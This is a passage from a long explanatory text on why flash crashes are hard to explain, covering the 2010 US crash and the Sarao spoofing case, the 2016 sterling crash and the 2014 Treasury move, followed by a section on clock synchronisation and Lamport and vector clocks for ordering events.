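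Within five days, then, the regulators had the fact that would become central to their explanation, but they did not yet know whether it mattered. The preliminary report noted that this trader and others had made sales of similar size before. One of its six working hypotheses was that falls in index products had spread to individual shares. Others concerned market makers withdrawing, stub quotes, and orders that automatically sell when a price drops. Staff had found no sign of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. On 24 May they still had not identified the exact causes, according to the futures industry association FIA (2010).

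Much of the work was assembling the data. The staff called reconstructing even a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking", because trading firms and exchanges recorded their data in different formats and did not collect all of it automatically. By the time of the preliminary report, the SEC had analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). It also had the best buying and selling prices for over 7,800 securities, on every exchange, for every millisecond of the day. In the E-mini, about 250 firms had handled trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 pm. The CFTC began with the ten accounts that had built up the largest bets on a rise and the ten with the largest bets on a fall.

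Over the following months the staff used order books to work out how much buying interest had remained at each moment. They also interviewed trading firms at length, which gave them information missing from the order records. A record can show that a firm withdrew its offers at 2:45, but not what its staff were worried about.

### The official explanation

The full report describes two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. The first began with the fund company's selling program, which targeted 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual orders and several programs that took price and time into account. Selling the same number on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

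High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 as the price fell. With too few other buyers, they began rapidly buying and reselling contracts among themselves. In the fifteen seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

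This trading inflated the volume that the sell program used to set its pace. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program's target for the next minute is about 900. If two firms then pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the program sells about another 900 although no new buyer has appeared.

The selling reached the share market through arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between similar products. They bought the cheap E-mini and sold SPY or baskets of shares. As share prices dropped, many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. They told investigators they had worried about faulty data, their own losses and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms offered worse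 prices or left the market, and some shares had no buyers left.

This mechanism is well evidenced, with figures for nearly every step, but the staff were more careful about cause. They concluded that automated execution of a large order "can trigger extreme price movements" when markets are under stress, which is weaker than saying this order was the sole cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

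### Was the sale large enough?

CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, objected on the day the report came out. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on the day of the crash. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund company made less than 5% of all sales. More than half of its selling came while the price was rising, and no other trader could see how much it planned to sell. The CME considered the selling an ordinary hedge, entered in small pieces that adjusted to the market.

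The CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures fit the official ones. According to the regulators, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000, or 53%, during the recovery.

The CME compared the sale with total volume, while the regulators compared it with trading by "fundamental" traders, those who ended up with a lasting position. Much of the total volume came from firms that bought and sold nearly equal amounts, so it is a poor guide to who was willing to hold the contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The gap of roughly 30,000 contracts was slightly less than the program had sold.

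Removing the program would close the gap, assuming everyone else still bought and sold the same amounts. But others were also selling heavily. The regulators put fundamental selling at about 15 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days, and without the program's 35,000 contracts it would still have been around eight times that level. So the CME was right that the market was falling for other reasons, though the program was also large compared with the available buyers, as the regulators said. These figures don't show how far prices would have fallen without it.

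### High-frequency traders under suspicion

In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the primary contributors to the crash, according to slides for an early version of the study *The Flash Crash*.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues could test the suspicion directly because the CME's records identified the account on each side of every trade. In *The Flash Crash*, the published version of that study, they sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it had traded regularly on the three previous days while keeping its net position very small relative to its volume. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

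For every second of trading, the researchers then compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price over that second and the twenty before it, to test whether the relationship on the previous three days still held during the crash. It did not hold for the market makers, but it hardly changed for the high-frequency traders while prices were falling. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on any of the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

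The early slides concluded that "High Frequency Traders did not cause the Flash Crash." The published paper claims only that these traders' trading pattern did not change, which is all the evidence supports. A firm can trade as usual and still make a fall worse, for instance by selling 2,000 contracts into a market with hardly any buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues also say that their baseline comparison does not identify cause, because prices and holdings affect each other.

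The study is also not fully independent of the official report. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of the paper. A journal accepted the paper more than five years after it was first submitted. Its lasting contribution is a record of what each group of accounts did, which replaced guesses about who withdrew.

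### Warning signs and broken links

Other researchers focused on the state of the market before the crash rather than on the big seller. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) examined "toxic" order flow, in which market makers lose money because the people trading with them know more than they do. Market makers may leave if this happens too often. The researchers' measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling across recent blocks. For example, a block of 50,000 contracts with 35,000 sold and 15,000 bought has an imbalance of 20,000, or 0.4 of the block.

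Easley and colleagues found that toxicity had risen for hours and days before the collapse. They argued that the crash might not have happened if liquidity providers had stayed in the market, and proposed a financial contract based on VPIN to help them manage the risk. O'Hara also served on the advisory committee that the CFTC and SEC set up to review the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko reached the opposite conclusion in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly and peaked after the crash, not before it. In a reply with the same main title, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) accused them of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". The timing of the peak depends on how researchers calculate VPIN, so more data would not settle the dispute unless they agreed on the method.

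Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, pointed to a different weakness, the link between the E-mini and SPY. Both follow the same index, so arbitrageurs normally keep their prices together. Just before the crash, this link broke, and a seller in Chicago could reach only the buyers there. At the worst point, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers of SPY were offering. Yueshen writes in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash.

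The fund company sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the break. The researchers estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which makes it partly a victim of the crash. Their evidence was unusually good because Waddell & Reed gave them its own trading data, but that firm also had the most to gain from being seen as a victim. Their explanation doesn't rule out that the sell program started the trouble. Yueshen still described the true cause as not understood.

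Aldrich and colleagues found another possible weakness in the public feed that reports share trades. Reports of SPY trades started to arrive late at about the time the crash began, so traders were seeing increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labeling the late reports as delayed, and the recovery followed immediately. Firms may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, then returned when they saw from the label that the reports were late. Alternatively, the rush of trading may have slowed the reporting. The researchers call their observations preliminary.

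If the label did help, that would weaken the usual explanation that the CME's five-second pause caused the recovery. The two events came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The regulators had also looked at data delays and did not believe they were the primary factor.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, British authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader from Hounslow in west London, at the request of the United States. Mondo Visione's *Futures Trader Charged With Illegally Manipulating Stock Market* (2015) reproduces the US Justice Department's announcement, which linked him directly to the crash. The CFTC brought a civil case alongside the criminal one.

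Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* describes what prosecutors say he did on 6 May. At about 12:17 pm New York time, he placed five orders to sell 600 E-mini contracts each, at neighbouring prices. He added a sixth at 2:13 pm, bringing the total to 3,600 contracts. He replaced or modified the orders more than 19,000 times, then cancelled them all at 2:40:12 pm, before any contracts had sold. At that moment, his orders were nearly as large as all the buy orders in the book combined.

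The original investigators had missed this. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, oversaw the agency's report. He told Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that his team had the CME's entire order book but did not look for spoofing because it was not on their radar. An attorney cited in Beeson's *CFTC, Feds Accuse UK HFT Trader Of Role In Flash Crash* (2015) said a whistleblower uncovered the scheme. The 2010 team focused on the largest traders and on completed trades, but Sarao's orders, if they affected the market, did so without being executed. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found them either, because their data left out unexecuted orders.

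Whether the orders contributed to the crash is a separate question. The government's expert witness, the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, stated that they had contributed to the order-book imbalance before liquidity deteriorated. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, a commentary on the case, objects that in a simple sense everyone who places an order contributes to one side of the book. The objection is fair because "contributed" leaves open how much difference the orders made.

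The timing also complicates the prosecution's case. Sarao cancelled his orders less than a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. If fake sell orders were pushing the price down, removing them should have eased the pressure. The government would have to argue that the apparent imbalance had already driven buyers away.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this idea using every change to the E-mini's order book, recorded to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders had built up in a pattern that fits Sarao's conduct, but only at prices some distance from where trading was taking place. On the days they sampled, imbalances that far from the market had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash from what he was doing. They found the official explanation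 consistent with the data, but could not rule out that some firm's program had been tracking the distant orders and withdrew from the market because of them.

The civil case ended in a settlement in 2016. Sarao admitted that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, including the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016). A second announcement reports a finding that he "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance" and puts his orders at 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book (CFTC, 2016). The settlement established his responsibility for manipulation, but it did not show that the crash would not have happened without him.

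The settlement gave Sarao's defenders an argument. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* points out that if he did the same thing thousands of times, his spoofing on 6 May does not explain why the market crashed that day. This shows that spoofing alone was not enough to cause the crash, though it may still have contributed on a day when buyers were already scarce.

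### Trigger and vulnerability

Much of the argument about 2010 comes from using "cause" to mean both a trigger and a vulnerability. A trigger is the event that set off the fall at that moment. A vulnerability is a market condition that let a modest shock do enormous damage. The official report includes both, with the sell program as the trigger and thin liquidity in tightly linked markets as the vulnerability. Prosecutors proposed another contributor to the imbalance. Easley and colleagues, and Menkveld and Yueshen, wrote mainly about vulnerabilities. Madhavan did too, in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), which links extreme price movements to the spread of trading across many venues.

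A theory about what triggered the crash and a theory about what made the markets vulnerable can both be true. If the links between markets broke, a large sale in Chicago would have done more harm than usual, so Menkveld and Yueshen's finding would strengthen the official account.

Some claims do conflict, and better records have settled several disputes about what traders did. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the fund company never placed orders designed to trade immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the company's own data and found that half of its orders were of that kind. Account-level records showed that high-frequency traders in the E-mini kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Order-level records revealed that spoofing had taken place.

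No record could show what would have happened if one participant had not traded, but comparisons with other days help a little. The fund company had made an equally large sale before without causing a crash, although it sold more slowly. Sarao manipulated the market on at least 11 other days, and no crash followed. Aldrich and colleagues compare 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar strain and the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed much the same path that afternoon but did not suddenly collapse. The comparison is imperfect, because regulators had changed the rules by then. These cases suggest that neither the strain nor Sarao's conduct was enough to cause the crash alone, but they do not show which of the conditions present on 6 May were necessary.

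Nobody can rerun the day with one seller removed, which would be a better test. Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts do not have the trading programs that were active on 6 May and cannot recreate the decisions of the people involved. They built a simulation in which a large sale under poor conditions produces a crash, and the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders taking liquidity to slower investors. The simulation shows that the official explanation is possible, but they acknowledge that other explanations could also fit.

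The competing accounts of the crash therefore differ mainly on its cause. They are broadly consistent on the sequence of events and much of the mechanism, apart from some details of timing across markets whose clocks did not match.

### Circuit breakers before the full report

The SEC introduced new safeguards before there was agreement on the cause of the crash. On 20 May 2010 its chairman, Mary Schapiro, described safeguards the agency was preparing with the exchanges "even as we work to understand the causes of the volatility", according to the SEC. On 10 June the agency approved circuit breakers for the shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes on every US market. On 10 September, 20 days before the full report, the SEC extended the rule to the roughly 1,000 companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded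 funds.

Schapiro gave the reasoning for trading pauses in CFTC and SEC's *Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues* (2010), the transcript of a meeting on 24 May. She said that a variety of factors had magnified the initial volatility, whatever the trigger turned out to be. A pause addresses that magnification by giving people time to check their data and return to the market, whether the selling began with a fund company, a spoofer or a faulty program.

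So the SEC could act without knowing the trigger, but it needed to know something about the mechanism. By mid-May the staff knew that buyers had briefly vanished, that the E-mini had recovered after its own automatic pause, and that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Some market participants thought this slowdown had made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. The new rule avoided the problem by pausing trading in a share on every exchange at once. If the staff had not looked at how the exchanges interacted in the preliminary investigation, the SEC might have copied the New York system and made the problem worse.

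Acting early on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse, as it did when Knight's staff removed the working code. The SEC limited this risk by starting with the largest companies and making the rule a trial that would expire on 10 December 2010. The rule's circuit breakers would have stopped the one-cent trades in Accenture but probably not the general fall of 5% or 6%, because about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price on 6 May. Separate circuit breakers for the whole market already existed, but the fall was too small to trigger them. In the autumn the regulators were still considering whether to change them.

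A regulator that has already chosen a remedy may also favour explanations that justify it. When the full report came out, Schapiro said that it "reaffirms the importance of a number of the actions we have taken", as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010). Nothing suggests that the staff changed their findings to support those actions, and later researchers with no stake in the circuit breakers confirmed much of the report. But the strongest evidence for pauses was the E-mini's rebound after a five-second pause, and the late trade reports leave some doubt about what caused that rebound.

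Circuit breakers also did not stop spoofing. Sarao's admitted manipulation continued until at least 10 March 2014, almost four years after the CFTC obtained the order book containing his orders from 6 May 2010.

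## The 2016 sterling crash: when no one holds the whole record

In 2010, regulators could obtain every order for the E-mini because the contract traded on a single exchange. Nobody could do the same for the pound on 7 October 2016, when it lost about 9% of its value against the dollar in less than a minute. Currency trading is spread over many platforms and private deals, with no central record. In an account published 98 days later, central banks attributed the crash to a combination of factors and did not identify a trigger. More complete data might not have been enough to find one, since US regulators had much better records of a similar event in 2014 and did not name a single cause either.

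### A market without a central record

*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) puts turnover in the foreign exchange spot market, where people swap currencies immediately, at over $5 trillion a day. Much of this trading is "over the counter", meaning two parties agree a price directly. A company that needs dollars might ask a dealer bank for a price. Two dealers can quote different prices at the same moment, and neither has to quote at all.

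A dealer that buys £10 million from a client can sell the pounds to another dealer, often through an electronic platform. It can also keep them until a second client wants to buy, in which case only the dealer and its two clients have a record of the trades. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported in *How large are FX dealers' trade internalisation ratios?* (2016) that solid data on this practice, called internalisation, were scarce.

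The trading platforms show only part of the market. Thomson Reuters ran one of the main platforms, which normally handled 5% to 10% of spot trading between the pound and the dollar, according to Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff. Traders could also buy and sell sterling futures on the CME in Chicago.

As a result, people could not agree on how far the pound had fallen. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Markets Media that the lowest confirmed trade on its platform was at $1.1491. Dew's *Carney calls for sterling flash crash investigation* gave a low of $1.1841, while Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* reported lows of $1.12 or $1.06, depending on the data provider. From a starting price of $1.26, these figures imply a fall of between 6% and 16%. The difference can cost people money because some orders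 take effect only if the price reaches a set level.

### The night of 7 October

The crash came shortly after midnight in London, early in the Asian trading day. All times here are British Summer Time.

The first stage was fast but orderly. Just before 00:07, the Reuters platform held about £60 million of orders near the market price. Between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11, about £252 million changed hands there, mostly from sellers accepting whatever price buyers offered. The pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494. Buying and selling prices stayed close until about 00:07:14, so people could still trade normally.

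By 00:07:17 there were almost no orders to buy pounds on the main spot platform, and the price jumped from one trade to the next. Trading in sterling futures on the CME paused automatically, so some dealers lost the reference price they used to set their spot quotes. The BIS investigators thought that the pause and the lack of spot orders had encouraged these dealers to withdraw, leaving even fewer buyers.

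Orders returned after about half a minute, then thinned out again a minute later. Buy orders nearly disappeared shortly after 00:09, and the order book began to refill at about 00:09:30. The pound regained most of its loss within ten minutes, though trading conditions took hours to return to normal.

Analysts give very different lengths for the episode. Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, an industry presentation, counts 15 seconds of falling prices and 30 seconds of dysfunction, while Schroeder and colleagues treat the crash as lasting 21 minutes. They differ mostly over when the market had recovered. Sinclair also reports that the decline began on several trading venues within millionths of a second of each other. Either one firm selling on several venues at once or automated traders copying each other's prices could have caused this. An investigator with records from only one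 venue could not tell which had happened.

### What the central banks could see

On the day of the crash, Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of England, asked the BIS Markets Committee to investigate. Bank of England staff led the work, and central bank governors approved the report at their January meeting, according to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). The committee published it on 13 January 2017, 98 days after the crash, and some of that time may have been spent waiting for the meeting.

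The investigators had data on orders and individual trades from the Reuters platform and the CME, according to FX Markets' *BIS finds sterling crash was due to 'confluence of factors'*. Central banks added what they had learned from talking to market participants. But most spot trading normally took place elsewhere, and the trade data was anonymised, so it could not show whether the early selling came from one firm or many.

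BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) puts significant weight on the time of day. Fewer people trade sterling at that hour, and the staff on duty often had less experience with it and lower risk limits. The investigators thought some of these staff also knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions, and that this amplified the fall.

They also gave weight to banks hedging options. Suppose a client has bought the right to sell a bank £100 million at $1.20 per pound. While the pound is at $1.26, the client will probably never use this right, and the bank might sell £20 million in advance as protection. If the pound drops to $1.22, the bank is more likely to have to buy at an unfavourable price, so it might sell another £20 million. This protects the bank, but it also means a falling price leads to more selling. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically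 once the price falls to a set level, have the same effect.

The report ranked these influences in words. In passages reposted by Trading Game, it said that options hedging "appears to have played an important role" and that stop-loss orders "may also have had an impact". It judged that a news story published after the fall began had probably added only "marginal weight".

Many traders had suspected a "fat finger" error, such as someone adding a zero to an order. The investigators could not rule out such an error or market abuse "given the incomplete data set", but found little or no hard data to support either, according to BusinessLIVE's *Report on sterling flash crash is out* (2017). The lack of supporting data is weak evidence against a mistake, because a mistaken order on another platform would not have appeared in the data. And if a trader had typed the wrong total into a program that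 splits large orders, the result would have looked like a series of ordinary small sales.

The investigators also did not consider the conduct of particular firms, so they left open who was responsible. The *Financial Times* had reported in December that regulators were looking at a trader at Citi in Japan. The bank said its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market.

Eleven days after the report came out, Chris Salmon, the Bank of England's head of markets, said in *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017) that being able to describe how the crash unfolded did not mean the Bank could explain why it happened on 7 October. The investigators had much of the sequence and a plausible mechanism, but not the cause.

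Salmon compared the crash with the two trading days after Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016, when the pound fell 11% and the market kept working. Dealers had prepared for the vote by cutting their positions, adjusting their algorithms and planning for sharp moves. So a large fall in the pound does not always stop the market from working. But the two events differed in preparation, news and speed, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

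### What finer data added

The Bank of England published a more detailed study, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, on 27 October 2017, 385 days after the crash. In it, Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) asked whether the selling was heavy enough to explain the fall. They used past trading to estimate how far the pound usually moves when sell orders exceed buy orders by a given amount, allowing for large orders that traders split into small ones.

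By this estimate, the selling on the Reuters platform should have pushed the pound down by 1.03% to 2.87%. The pound fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, so selling alone could explain the start of the crash. But the full fall was more than three times the top of that range.

The most natural explanation for the gap is that buyers withdrew, so each sale moved the price more than usual. The researchers thought the futures pause and staff with less authority to take risks might have contributed, but found it "difficult to know what weight to place on these different explanations". The estimate may also overstate the gap, because it assumes that selling on the Reuters platform was a fair guide to selling elsewhere, and other venues may have seen unusually heavy selling. The study was not a fully independent check on the BIS report, since Liam Crowley-Reidy helped to lead one and co-wrote the other.

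Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had different records. European rules required both parties to report each derivatives trade, including contracts to exchange currencies at a later date. Schroeder and colleagues used these reports in a study that the FCA published in June 2018. The data covered an estimated 90% of the pound-dollar derivatives market and included 30,442 trades by 4,406 participants during the 21 minutes. This time, the researchers could sort traders into dealers, other financial firms, and companies and individuals outside finance.

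During the crash, dealers' trading dropped to less than 1% of its normal average, and a round trip of buying and selling cost about 60 times as much as usual. Trading between dealers fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%. Dealers normally use these trades to offset the risks they take on from clients, but in the crash they could do this for only 31% of client trades. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms stepped in to buy, though at worse prices for the sellers.

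Some of these contrasts are probably overstated. The researchers compared the crash with averages from the days before and after, which included the busy London afternoon, so part of the drop in dealer trading was due to the time of day.

The identified trades made it possible to test competing theories of why dealers withdrew. One was the "toxic order flow" theory, which Easley and colleagues had applied to the 2010 crash. Schroeder and colleagues found no support for it here, since dealers seemed to be better informed than their clients. The evidence better fitted two other explanations, that dealers could not offload their risks and that trouble fed back between the spot and derivatives markets. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) estimates that this feedback made conditions in the spot market 12% worse.

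But the crash began in the spot market, for which the researchers had quoted prices but no record of who traded. Their detailed data came from the derivatives market, to which the crash spread. Those reports were timed only to the second, and the two parties to a trade sometimes gave different times. The researchers kept the time from the more complete report, or the earlier time if both were equally complete. This was reasonable for measuring activity over 21 minutes, but not precise enough to find out who moved first in a fall that took eight seconds to get going. The study did not investigate the trigger, and when it was published, 613 days after the crash, the FCA said there was still "no precise answer" to how the crash started.

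### The US Treasury market as a control

If missing data were the only problem, a similar event with good records should have been easier to explain. The closest comparison is the sudden move in US Treasury securities (US government bonds) on 15 October 2014. A bond's yield, the annual return to a new buyer, falls when its price rises.

The yield on ten-year Treasuries had been falling since 8:30 am in New York, when the government released slightly disappointing retail sales figures. Then, with no further news, it dropped from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, and was back at 1.99% by 9:44:35. These were large moves for one of the world's most heavily traded markets. The yield's range that day was 0.37 percentage points, and since 1998 it had moved further within a day only three times, each after a major policy announcement.

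Staff from five US agencies published their findings on 13 July 2015, 271 days later. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) draws on data from the CME and the two main electronic platforms on which dealers trade Treasuries. The data identified participants and let staff reconstruct the order books to the millisecond or finer. Staff also obtained data for 16 other days, four of them volatile, to show what was unusual.

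| | Sterling, BIS account | Sterling, FCA account | Treasuries, joint staff account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation time | 98 days | 613 days | 271 days |
| Main trading records | One spot platform and CME futures | About 90% of derivatives trading | Two main dealer platforms and CME futures |
| Participants identified | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main gaps | Most other spot trading | Who traded in the spot market | Trades with customers, swaps and options |

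With these records, the staff could reject explanations that BIS had to leave open for sterling. They found no exceptionally large trade, or series of linked trades, that seemed to have caused the move. Two fairly large purchases of futures, worth about $300 million and $210 million, took place near the start, but orders of that size were common on other days and did not normally move prices much. Few stop-loss orders had taken effect.

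The staff could even test the purpose of some of the trading. High-speed trading firms, which the staff called principal trading firms, bought heavily as prices rose. An analysis of individual algorithms found that most of these purchases increased the firms' existing exposure, so they were unlikely to have been hedges against risks the firms had taken on while selling to others.

Yet the staff found that "no single cause is apparent in the data". Some of their unanswered questions concerned events that were fully recorded. During the rise in prices, for example, 14.9% of ten-year trading on the electronic cash platform was "self-trading", in which the same firm is on both sides. The share on comparison days was 5.6%. This can happen when two of a firm's programs trade with each other. Self-trading accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buying over selling, but the staff did not know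 whether it had helped cause the price move.

The reversal was equally hard to explain. The futures exchange showed traders only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the market. At about 9:39, prices had risen far enough to reveal some large sell orders that were already in the system. Prices began to fall at the same time, though most of those orders never traded. Automated traders may have seen the orders and stopped buying, or the timing may have been a coincidence. To find out, investigators would need to know what those traders' programs would have done if the orders had stayed hidden.

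This control is imperfect because the Treasury records had gaps too, most importantly in the options data. Some market participants thought that dealers hedging options had exaggerated the move, the same effect that BIS considered important for sterling, but the staff had little data with which to check. Researchers were still widening the search years later, when *Retrospective* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020) examined the market for mortgage bonds on the same day. Better data might have led to a firmer conclusion about options, but it would not have settled the effect of the self-trading, because the staff could already see those trades.

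### Three meanings of "no single cause"

"No single cause" could mean that investigators lack the records to find one. This is true of the trigger of the sterling crash. One firm may have mistakenly sold far more than it intended, or many firms may have happened to sell at once, and BIS could not tell these possibilities apart from the records it had. For Treasuries, the staff could examine the main trading platforms in detail, so the missing records were mainly those of options and trades with customers.

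It could also mean that removing any one of several factors would have prevented the crash. "Confluence of factors" suggests this, but nobody has demonstrated it for sterling. The quiet hour after midnight comes every night without a crash, so the time of day is not enough by itself to cause one, but that doesn't show that the crash needed a quiet hour. The Treasury staff likewise found several factors that together helped to explain the conditions, without establishing that each was necessary.

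Or it could mean that investigators identified several contributing factors but did not work out how much each one mattered. This best describes the Treasury findings. The staff measured what each type of firm did, but a firm type's share of trading doesn't show how much of the event it caused. High-speed firms made up 73.5% of trading on the electronic cash platform as prices rose, but some of their programs were buying aggressively while others were supplying the bonds. The sterling investigators went a little further by ranking factors in words, and the Bank of England estimated how much of the fall the observed selling could explain. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, experts singled out particular causes but disagreed about them.

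When an incident needed several factors together, those factors may not have separate weights. In the invented auction for memory chips, removing either bidding program would have prevented the whole price increase, so each would get 100% of the blame. Investigators could still split the blame equally, but that split would be a convention rather than a finding.

Better records help most when the problem is missing evidence. With a record of every sterling trade on every venue that identified the firms, investigators could probably have found out who sold first and whether anyone had made a mistake. They still could not have been sure that the same selling would have been harmless at three in the afternoon, when London's dealers were at work.

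## Putting events in order: clocks and shared audit trails

A complete record of the sterling crash would have come from many machines, each with its own clock. To find out who sold first, investigators would have had to merge the machines' records into one sequence. Timestamps can establish the order only when events are further apart than the clocks' possible errors. Another method ignores clocks and orders events by what information each machine had received when it acted. Since the 2010 crash, US regulators have been building a shared record that uses both methods.

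### How far apart events must be

Suppose one trading venue records a sale at 10:00:00.100 and another records a purchase at 10:00:00.120, 20 milliseconds later. Each venue keeps its clock within 50 milliseconds of the true time, so the sale could have happened between .050 and .150, and the purchase between .070 and .170. If the sale happened at .140 and the purchase at .080, the purchase came first by 60 milliseconds, even though both clocks were within their limits.

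Timestamps from two clocks show which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' tolerances. If each clock may be off by 50 milliseconds, the timestamps must be more than 100 milliseconds apart. To order events recorded 20 milliseconds apart, both clocks would have to be accurate to better than 10 milliseconds.

An investigator could still estimate a 68% chance that the sale came first, assuming that every error within the tolerance is equally likely and that the two clocks err independently. That is too weak to support a finding about who started a crash. Comparing more pairs of events may not help much, because a clock that is 40 milliseconds fast at ten o'clock is probably still about 40 milliseconds fast a minute later, and it distorts every comparison in the same direction.

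Events stamped by a single clock don't have this problem unless somebody resets the clock between them. This is one reason investigators in 2010 could order events within the E-mini market more confidently than events across markets.

Investigators can sometimes detect a clock error from the records alone. *Time out of joint*, a blog post about trading systems, describes a hypothetical data centre where one server's clock runs 10 milliseconds ahead of another's. The fast server stamps an order as it goes out, and the slow server stamps the market's response. If the response takes less than 10 milliseconds, it appears to come before the order. The post links this error to a finding by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, against a firm whose reports had the same fault. Such timestamps must be wrong because a market cannot respond to an order it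 has not received, so the sequence of the two events is clear without a clock.

### Causal order and logical clocks

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport built a general method on this reasoning in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He considered a set of processes (running programs) that communicate only by sending messages, and defined when one event "happened before" another:

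- If a single process does two things, the earlier one precedes the later one.
- Sending a message precedes receiving it.
- If A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C.

The result is a causal order, in which A precedes B only if information could have passed from A to B. The order is partial, meaning that some pairs of events have no order. Lamport called such events concurrent. They may be hours apart on the clock, so long as neither could have affected the other.

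Lamport's logical clock is a counter that numbers events consistently with this order:

1. Each process starts its counter at zero and adds one for every event.
2. Every message carries the sender's current number.
3. A process that receives a message first raises its counter to the message's number, if that is higher, and then adds one as usual.

The invented auction for memory chips has three processes: Program A, Program B and the auction site. In the table, A makes a bid, the site sends B the new price, and B bids higher. Before B receives the new price, it looks up chip prices elsewhere. The last column shows a vector clock, a later refinement.

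| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock (A, site, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a bid | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B looks up chip prices | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Site receives A's bid | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Site sends the new price to B | 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| B receives the new price | 4 | 1, 2, 2 |
| B sends a higher bid | 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Site receives B's bid | 6 | 1, 3, 3 |

When B receives the new price, B's counter is at 1 and the message carries a 3, so B raises its counter to 3 and then to 4.

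An event that could have influenced another always has the lower number, so an investigator can rule out influence from a higher number to a lower one, or between equal numbers. But a lower number does not show that influence was possible. For example, B's lookup has the number 1 and the site's receipt of A's bid has the number 2, yet the lookup could not have affected the receipt because no message passed from B to the site between them.

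Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern described independently in the late 1980s, solve this problem. Each process keeps a list with one counter for every process and adds one to its own counter at each event. Messages carry the whole list, and the receiver takes the larger value in each position before adding one to its own counter. One event precedes another exactly when none of its numbers is higher than the other's in the same position and at least one is lower. The lookup (0, 0, 1) and the receipt (1, 1, 0) are each higher in at least one position, so they are concurrent. A's bid (1, 0, 0) precedes B's bid (1, 2, 3). Vector clocks make messages longer, since a plain vector clock for 10,000 processes attaches 10,000 numbers to each message.

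A vector clock shows only that one event could have influenced another. B had received the new price when it bid, but the clock values would be the same if B had ignored that price and based its bid on the news.

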